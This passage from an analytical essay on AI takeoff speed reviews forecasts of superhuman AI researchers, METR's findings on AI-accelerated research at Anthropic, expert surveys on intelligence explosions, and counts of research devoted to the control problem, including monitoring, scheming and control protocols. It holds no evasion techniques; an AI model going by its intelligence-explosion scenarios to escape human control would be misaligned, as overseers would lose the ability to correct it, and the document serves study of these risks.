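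Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a company would have a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
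| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method in the table assumes that research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, keeps improving at its recent rate. The two dates differ because only some of the later forecasts allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The method based on staff reports gives the latest date, though those reports may be too optimistic. Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year if a software explosion happens, so it isn't evidence that one will.

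The full model simulates AI progress many times with different inputs, and the forecasters discard every run that does not match METR's figures. In the runs that remain, AI in September 2026 typically already has the research taste of a median human researcher, and automation speeds up progress from there. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because this implied slower growth in the speed-up than in most of the remaining runs. This filtering carries over any error in the 1.7. It also selects runs that were very unlikely under the model, and whose inputs may be unrealistic in other ways.

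The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use data from Anthropic and several use the same rise in its index. Still, even a straight-line extension of recent progress gives a date of 2027, so the forecast does not depend on assuming explosive progress.

After weighing these results, the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. Mowshowitz puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

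The 35–65% forecast also bears on takeoff speed. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything can also do AI research, and no company was known to have a Superhuman AI Researcher in November 2026. If an AI that beats top experts arrives before 2028, the two milestones will be less than fourteen months apart. The forecasters therefore give at least a 35% chance that the second milestone will quickly follow the first, though an AI that beats top experts may not yet be "far beyond" human ability.

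### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had been rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

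At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different account. He said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort just to keep its index rising steadily. AI may be supplying that extra effort, which would make it a major cause of the gains without making them come any faster. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But the October account is some evidence against the same acceleration happening everywhere, since Google DeepMind also has leading models and far more computing power than most companies.

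METR's time horizons provide a rough check using public models from all companies. Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days from 2023 onwards. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), which is only about 20% faster. The two figures are not strictly comparable because METR has added harder tasks, and they exclude models the companies have not released. Still, the industry as a whole may have sped up much less than Anthropic.

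### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining loop

Even if METR is right about the speed-up, progress may not keep accelerating. If the pace doubles once and then stays there, each year brings two years of progress at the old rate, which is rapid but not an intelligence explosion. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

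In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson writes that the study made him much more confident that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, more work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

The first step now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index brought a large rise in AI's useful work. His view of the second changed little. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views. For example, if labour and computing power are weighted equally, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 would mean that unlimited AI labour could at most double the speed of software progress, but the calculation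 above puts the AI-attributable part at 2.4. At an elasticity of 0.7, however, the ceiling is about five times, so a shortage of computing power could still stop the acceleration later. Some algorithms may also become possible only at larger scales of training, which a fixed stock of chips would not allow.

On the third step, Davidson argues that sceptics who don't attribute the recent acceleration to AI still need another explanation for it. If progress was easier than expected, for example because reinforcement learning worked so well, then each unit of research effort produces more than he had thought, which also strengthens the loop, provided the easy progress was not a one-time gain.

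The staff reports allow a rough test of the loop's present strength against Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the capabilities index. On METR's graph, Anthropic's scores are rising by about 29 points a year. If AI gave employees no benefit a year ago and makes them 12 times as productive now, each point has multiplied their productivity by

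12^(1/29) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point, the same as Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate. The true gain is probably smaller, since employees were already using AI a year ago and tend to overestimate how much it helps. The test also assumes that Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's. On these figures, the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

But the gap could close soon. If each point raises productivity by 15%, productivity would double about every five points, or every two months at the current pace. Employees said their latest doubling took "a few months", which may not be much slower.

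### Data that would settle it

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it is not confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times during the study. The most useful missing figures are the ones on algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed. If the company published them, perhaps after a delay, outsiders could tell whether its methods had begun to improve faster. Comparable scores for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models, including unreleased ones, along with the date each model finished training, would show whether Anthropic is unusual.

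A company could measure AI's share of the acceleration by giving its newest model to some randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others, then comparing how much the two groups achieve. Unlike a poll, this would measure results. It would miss benefits that spread between teams, and a company racing its rivals might be unwilling to withhold its best model from some of its teams.

The index will also provide a test over the coming year. At 29 points a year, each further ten points takes about four months. That interval should stay roughly constant if the acceleration was a one-time change, but shrink if AI's help is compounding, even though training compute grows no faster than before. A shrinking interval would not show whether r is above 1 after full automation, because progress can speed up while AI takes over more tasks and then slow down once it has taken over all of them.

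The unredacted version of METR's report already contains some of this evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for that version, which would let people outside Anthropic and METR examine the evidence without showing competitors how to go faster.

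## What surveys of AI experts say about takeoff speed

Survey organisers have seldom asked AI researchers how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. When they have, the typical answer has been about a 10% chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives within two years of human-level AI, and this has hardly changed since 2013. Unlike METR's evidence, which came from inside one company, the surveys cover researchers across the whole field, but most of those researchers have never worked at a leading AI company.

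### Two years and thirty years after human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the results of a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. A short version of the paper appeared in 2014. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then gave the probability that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions. These were the median answers:

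| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure is as high as 75% largely because 72 of the 170 replies came from people who attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom describe this group as committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The most-cited authors gave the same event a median probability of 50%. The unweighted average of the four group medians is about 64%.

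Individual answers also varied widely. The mean probability for two years was 19%, almost twice the median of 10%, because some respondents gave much higher probabilities than the rest. For thirty years, the mean was 62%, below the median, because some respondents gave very low probabilities. The mean is the better figure for someone who doesn't know which respondents to trust and so weights them all equally.

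AI Impacts has since put similar questions to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, use a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask about a higher endpoint, AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions. Their results therefore don't extend Müller and Bostrom's, but the wording stayed nearly the same across their own three surveys:

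| Median probability, given high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster global technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster global technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

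OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents in 2022 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and respondents in 2023 gave it the same chance by 2047. The median answers about takeoff speed did not change. Researchers seem to have decided that human-level AI was closer, but not that takeoff would be faster. However, many individual answers about takeoff could have changed without moving the medians.

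Anyone who gives a 10% chance to a takeoff within two years can give at most 10% to one within a single year. The figure also assumes that human-level AI exists. Someone who accepted both central estimates from 2023, and thought that the speed of takeoff did not depend on the date, would calculate

0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05,

or a 5% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2047 and far superhuman AI follows within two years.

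That estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with Forethought's 60% probability of three years of AI progress in one, because the two start from different points. Forethought starts counting when AI can do all AI research, while AI Impacts starts when machines can do everything, including physical work such as wiring a house. The 2023 respondents expected AI research to be among the last jobs that machines take over, later even than surgery. The other occupations they expected to be among the last were most often computing and mathematical ones. But if companies automate AI research first, as they are now trying to do, much of an intelligence explosion could happen before AI Impacts' two years begin.

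### The explosion argument

AI Impacts also asked respondents to judge an argument. It states that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. Within less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents chose one of five bands for how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". Katja Grace and four colleagues published the 2016 answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017):

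| Quite likely (81–100%) | Likely (61–80%) | About even (41–60%) | Unlikely (21–40%) | Quite unlikely (0–20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 17% | 21% | 24% | 26% |

The median answer was "about even", but only just, since half the respondents chose that band or a higher one and half chose a lower one. Only about a fifth chose "about even" itself. If each respondent's estimate were the midpoint of the band they chose, the average probability would be 43%.

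In 2022, 54% chose "about even" or higher, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and in 2023 the median was again "about even". The rise from 50% in 2016 to 54% in 2022 is too small to count as a trend. Each participant saw only some of the questions, and 232 people answered this one in 2016, 386 in 2022 and 299 in 2023, according to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). Even if opinion had not changed, random samples the size of the first two would differ by four points or more about a third of the time.

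The later results are easy to misread because a misprint in the journal version's chart reverses the percentage ranges, so that "quite likely" is labeled 0–20%.

A respondent could consistently call the argument correct and still think a fast takeoff improbable. The argument is only about what the loop could do. It applies only after AI has taken over nearly all research and development, allows almost five years, and concerns technology in general. This may be why the median respondent rated the argument "about even" but gave only 20% to dramatically faster progress within two years. Depending on the question, a reader could take 10%, 20% or about 50% from the same survey as the experts' probability of an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an explosion but gave the possibility substantial weight.

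The 2023 survey's answers are now three years old, so they can't show how researchers reacted to AI agents that work for hours unaided, or to METR's findings at Anthropic. Grace wrote in July 2025, in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but they were not on AI Impacts' blog in January 2026.

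### A panel's 23% for rapid progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI finishes years' worth of research within weeks, beats every human programmer and finds new cancer treatments on its own. It reported a 28% chance for a slow scenario.

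The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this way of presenting the results. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched each scenario, not how probable each scenario was. The institute later corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

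Two experts could both answer 23% but expect different things. One might be certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which 23% of the panel will call rapid, and see no chance of unmistakably rapid progress. The other might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will.

Even a true probability for the rapid scenario would measure only how likely AI is to be in a certain state in a particular year, not how fast takeoff would be. AI could reach that state gradually or suddenly. Slow progress up to 2030 would also be compatible with a fast takeoff in 2032.

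### Twenty-five interviews and how the press reported them

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI automating AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse.

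The interviewers asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion and which parts of the idea they doubted, but the paper gives no probabilities. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) made the answers sound more uniform than they were, reporting that all but two of the 25 experts "said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion". The closest passage in the paper describes all but two as comfortable discussing, "or at least speculating" about, an explosion as if it would naturally follow from automating AI research, while the other two disliked the term.

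Semafor's "could" roughly matches what Field and colleagues found. They write that only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and elsewhere that all but one acknowledged the possibility of autonomous improvement. But participants' willingness to discuss explosive growth does not mean they believed it would happen, since 16 of the 25 interviews contain scepticism about it.

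*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that participants accepted that AI can improve AI development, but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process, and how soon. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Many of the sceptics thought AI would first need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or research taste. One PhD student pointed out that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will transform a field, which makes it hard to train AI to find them.

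Academics were more sceptical than company researchers. Participants suggested several explanations:

- People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at AI companies.
- Company researchers have watched their own systems overtake earlier predictions.
- Companies answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate.
- Academics risk their reputations by taking the idea seriously. One participant said that raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

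The second explanation is a reason for outsiders to listen to company staff, while the first and third are reasons for caution. The fourth suggests that some academics may keep quiet about their views. The interviews can't establish how much each explanation contributes, so readers can't tell from the split alone which group is better informed.

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five AI researchers about how full automation would affect the pace of AI research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interview-based research that estimates a possible speed-up of 2 to 20 times. Researchers can therefore agree that automation would speed up AI research but disagree about whether takeoff would be fast.

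### Who chooses to answer

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers, and they looked for people who disagreed. But people who have written about self-improving AI, or who agree to talk about it for up to an hour, probably take it more seriously than most AI researchers do, so the 20 out of 25 can't be read as 80% of the profession.

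The counts also depend on how the team interpreted long conversations. One author identified the themes without a second person checking them, and the team used Claude to classify participants' positions for its charts.

Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics would refuse to take part in their survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, did refuse. He told them that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided" and called the questionnaire biased. To find out whether other sceptics were missing, they chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer, and three did. None of the three expected human-level AI later than the average for their group, but three people are far too few to show whether sceptics were missing, and the comparison covered arrival dates, not takeoff speed.

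The AI Impacts surveys had much larger samples but lower response rates, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If 54% of the 17% who took part rated the explosion argument "about even" or higher, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 9% to 92%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

Grace and colleagues give good reasons to think the real bias is much smaller. In 2023 they offered participants $50 and kept the invitation vague, so that people could not easily use their opinions to decide whether to respond. They then compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found most groups represented at similar rates. The largest difference was that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If industry researchers generally expect faster takeoffs, as the interviews suggest, this shortage would make the survey's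 takeoff estimates somewhat too low.

Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. That eases the worry about bias, but it also means most answers came from people who had not studied the question closely. The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire took about 15 minutes and asked for "current best guesses". Survey organisers have to choose between people who have thought hard about takeoff, often because they already found it plausible or alarming, and a broad sample made up mostly of people answering quickly.

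### How much the wording matters

The clearest evidence that wording affects answers comes from questions about dates. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. That gap is more than five times the 13-year shift in the date for tasks between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

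Experts' answers also depend on how a question is asked. When respondents had to name the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability, their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years when they had to give a probability for a fixed year. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. They did not test the takeoff questions this way, so nobody knows whether different wording would change the 10% figure for two years.

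Estimates of small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of existential risk, changing how the question was asked changed the public's estimates by a factor of about 750,000. People gave much lower estimates after seeing example odds for other rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less easily swayed, because they know the subject and are used to numbers.

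### What a survey probability can stand for

A survey can measure what a group of people believed at a certain time about a carefully described event. About half of the AI researchers surveyed gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at least a roughly even chance of being correct, and their median probability for a fast takeoff was 10%. These results contradict the common claims that AI researchers dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion or that they expect a fast takeoff.

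The share of people who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. If every researcher gave a fast takeoff a 45% chance, none of them would think it more likely than not, but it would still be a serious possibility. If a tenth of them were certain it would happen and the rest were certain it wouldn't, the average estimate would be 10%, even though none of them gave that estimate.

Large samples help with one kind of error. Müller and Bostrom's two-year answers had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. With 170 independent replies, the random error in the mean would be only about

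24 / √170 ≈ 1.8 points.

But averaging does not remove mistakes that respondents share. If most of them wrongly expect AI research to be one of the last jobs automated, surveying ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error around the average without correcting the mistake.

Some evidence suggests that experts shared a mistake about the pace of progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance of this happening by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. In November 2026, as Mowshowitz noted, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann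 hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof does not quite fit the 2023 survey's wording, which allowed no further human input.

Even a result that fitted the wording exactly would not show that the forecasts were unreasonable, since a 50% chance within 27 years leaves some chance within three. But the proof does suggest that respondents expected AI to improve too slowly, at least in mathematics. They could still be right about takeoff speed, because how fast AI improves after reaching human level is a separate question from how soon it gets there.

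Nobody can score the takeoff forecasts until human-level AI exists, by which time they may be of little use. Short-term forecasts can be scored sooner. For example, the AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with what happened. Organisers of future surveys could ask for short-term forecasts alongside the takeoff questions, then check whether the most accurate forecasters also expect a faster takeoff.

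## How much expert attention the control problem receives

Recent counts put AI safety at about 2% to 8% of AI research, and a strict definition of the control problem brings the share to 1% or less. Nobody has counted work on the control problem by itself. Researchers instead count "AI safety", which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called a "fuzzy catch-all" in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. According to Semafor, the term's meaning had widened from existential risk to include problems such as bias. Mother Jones wrote in November 2026 that nonprofits worried mainly about existential risk had nearly monopolised the term.

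### People working full time on safety

A headcount posted online in 2025 put the number of people working full time on AI safety at about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its author estimated the size of 70 technical organisations and 49 others from their staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. The technical researchers' work is closer to the control problem, but some of them study how to stop users from tricking today's chatbots into giving harmful answers.

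The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time or outside the listed organisations. The author also keeps finding groups that had already existed for years. The estimate for 2016 has risen from under 50 technical researchers in an earlier version to over 100 now. One reader suggested that a similar error today would put the true current total 50–100% above the estimate, at 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. But part of the increase in the 2016 estimate came from a cruder method, which assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff.

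The field may also have grown a lot since then. A separate estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's total headcount in 2025. It is unclear how many of them will find jobs in the field.

### The share of research papers

In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model read only titles and abstracts. It labelled 999 of the 11,979 papers from 2026 as safety research, or 8.3%, with that year's NeurIPS still to come. For the whole period, the share was

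2,328 / 55,794 = 4.2%.

The team also sorted the safety papers into 17 subjects, so we can keep the same denominator and narrow the numerator:

| What counts as work on the control problem | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight, monitoring, scheming, control protocols and model organisms | 265 | 0.5% |
| The above plus alignment training | 722 | 1.3% |
| The above plus interpretability | 1,379 | 2.5% |
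| All 17 safety subjects | 2,328 | 4.2% |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. Model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study them. These subjects are close to Good's worry about a machine cleverer than its makers, and only 14 of the 55,794 papers were about control protocols or model organisms. But the 0.5% is too strict a count, because researchers also hope to control more capable AI by training it to behave as intended, or by using interpretability to work out what is happening inside it. A lot of safety work also appears in preprints, company reports and blog posts and never reaches these conferences.

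The 2.5% figure is probably a better match for the control problem in the broad sense. If the mix of subjects was the same in 2026 as over the whole period, the broad definition would cover about 5% of that year's papers and the strict definition about 1%.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown data project, uses a much larger set of articles. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. ETO deliberately uses a broad definition of AI safety. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, includes themes such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which have little to do with controlling AI more capable than people.

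ETO's data for 2019–2024 imply that closer to 3% of AI articles are about safety. In ETO's tables, the 11,829 safety articles with American authors make up 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine at roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. However, ETO changed its database between editions, so the increase from 2% may not be real.

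ETO's broad definition gives a lower figure (3%) than the conference count (8%) mainly because they cover different years. Safety made up only 1.9% of the conference papers between 2019 and 2024, but its share passed 6% in 2025, after ETO's data end.

### Staff, computing power and money at AI companies

AI companies rarely reveal how many people they have working on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked them how many technical staff their safety research teams had. Five returned the survey, but only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing a model's rules.

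The Index also gives companies separate grades for current harms and existential safety. Seven of the nine companies got a lower grade for existential safety, and none got a higher one. The grades measure quality more than effort, but they are a reason not to assume that a company's safety staff mostly work on the control problem.

For a March 2026 Bloomberg column, republished in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai estimated the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%. The search included fellows on temporary contracts and people trying to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, so a count of people working on control would be lower.

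OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none supplied another. Anthropic said Glass.ai's figure of 119 for Anthropic's staff missed many people, because safety work is part of all its key teams.

The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including salespeople. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Hiring salespeople lowers the share of staff who work on safety, even if no researchers are moved to other work. The share of research staff who work on safety is probably well above 3.4%.

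Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. It also notes that some safety research relies more on people than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

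One week at one company is weak evidence about the rest of the industry, and the company itself decided what to count as safety. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures, which would at least provide an outside check.

Spending is harder to establish. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 costs lists $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.9 billion for staff, but has no separate entry for safety. If 6% of the research computing had gone to safety, that share would have cost about $250 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that covers curing disease as well as what it calls AI resilience.

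Pledges can also go unfulfilled. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the promised resources and that OpenAI disbanded it after less than a year. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by August 2024.

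*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety had been falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. But this method gives a short announcement the same weight as a major research project. Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before and simply writing more about its products.

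### How many researchers want more safety research

Many researchers who do not work on safety think it deserves more attention. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% of respondents said society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from just under half in 2016. The figure was already 69% in the 2022 survey, so almost all of the increase came before ChatGPT.

The question defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities, and gave policy research on how the public could benefit most from AI as one example. The same survey included a question about the narrower problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals people intend. Most respondents called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other AI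 problems. The 70% therefore does not measure the share of researchers who would put the control problem first.

Concern about AI is also much more common than work on making it safe. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That is more than three times the number of safety staff Glass.ai found, though the two counts cover slightly different companies.

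Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cites polling in which 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. Public concern can pressure companies and governments, but it should not be counted as expert attention.

### Growth since the early 2010s

Someone who was around the field in 2015 recalls that at most 30 people were then researching existential risks from AI. The publicity that followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 did not immediately produce a large research field. According to the 2025 headcount, the field grew fairly slowly until about 2020 and much faster afterwards. Its author had counted about 400 people in 2022, 300 of whom did technical research.

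At the three conferences, the biggest jump in safety's share came later still:

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. But the conferences also accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall, so safety's share grew by a factor of

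111 / 4.4 ≈ 25.

ETO counted about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022 and 45,000 for 2018–2023, an increase of 50%. Their share of AI research stayed at about 2% because the rest of the field was also growing quickly.

The number of safety researchers may have grown more slowly than AI research as a whole. Between 2022 and 2025, the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers doubled, while the conferences' output grew about 2.5-fold. The number of safety papers grew more than 15-fold in the same period.

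Most of the additional papers came from researchers outside the established safety organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers that the team could check in 2026.

Russell expected control to become a central part of AI research, and these papers may be a sign that this is happening. Researchers who make chatbots more reliable may also now describe the same work as safety or alignment. We can't tell from titles and abstracts alone which explanation matters more. A review would help, in which people who know the field read a random sample of the papers from each year and judge how many are about AI that its makers could not easily supervise.

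## Whether expert attention is evidence about takeoff

The control problem's share of AI research is small but growing, and people draw three conclusions from that. Some find the small share reassuring, since the researchers who know AI best would presumably work on the problem if they saw serious danger. Others think it shows almost nothing about takeoff, because researchers choose their subjects for many other reasons. Still others see a warning in how fast the share has grown.

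### How far low attention should move an estimate

Low expert attention to the control problem is evidence against a fast takeoff only if it is less probable when a fast takeoff is coming than when one is not. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, the observation should not change anyone's estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the observation counts against a fast takeoff.

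Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. Someone gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance and then learns that less than a tenth of AI research is about the control problem. Suppose attention this low has a probability of 0.8 if a fast takeoff is coming and 0.9 if it isn't. The estimate then falls only slightly:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.87 ≈ 27.6%.

With 0.3 in place of 0.8, it falls by more than half:

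0.09 / (0.09 + 0.63) = 12.5%.

One justification for the 0.9 in both versions is that most specialised branches of a science are small, and researchers would have little reason to join this one in large numbers if nothing dramatic were coming. The number is below 1 because publicity or fashion can enlarge a field anyway.

The real disagreement is over the choice between 0.8 and 0.3. For a coming fast takeoff to raise attention, experts have to see it coming, and enough of them then have to change what they work on. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that they see it, and a one-in-three chance that enough of them act if they do. Both happen one time in nine, so attention stays low with a probability of

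0.9 × (1 − 1/9) = 0.8.

To get 0.3, the chance that experts would notice a fast takeoff in advance and the chance that they would act on it each have to be about 82%. Anyone who finds low attention strongly reassuring must therefore think both are very likely.

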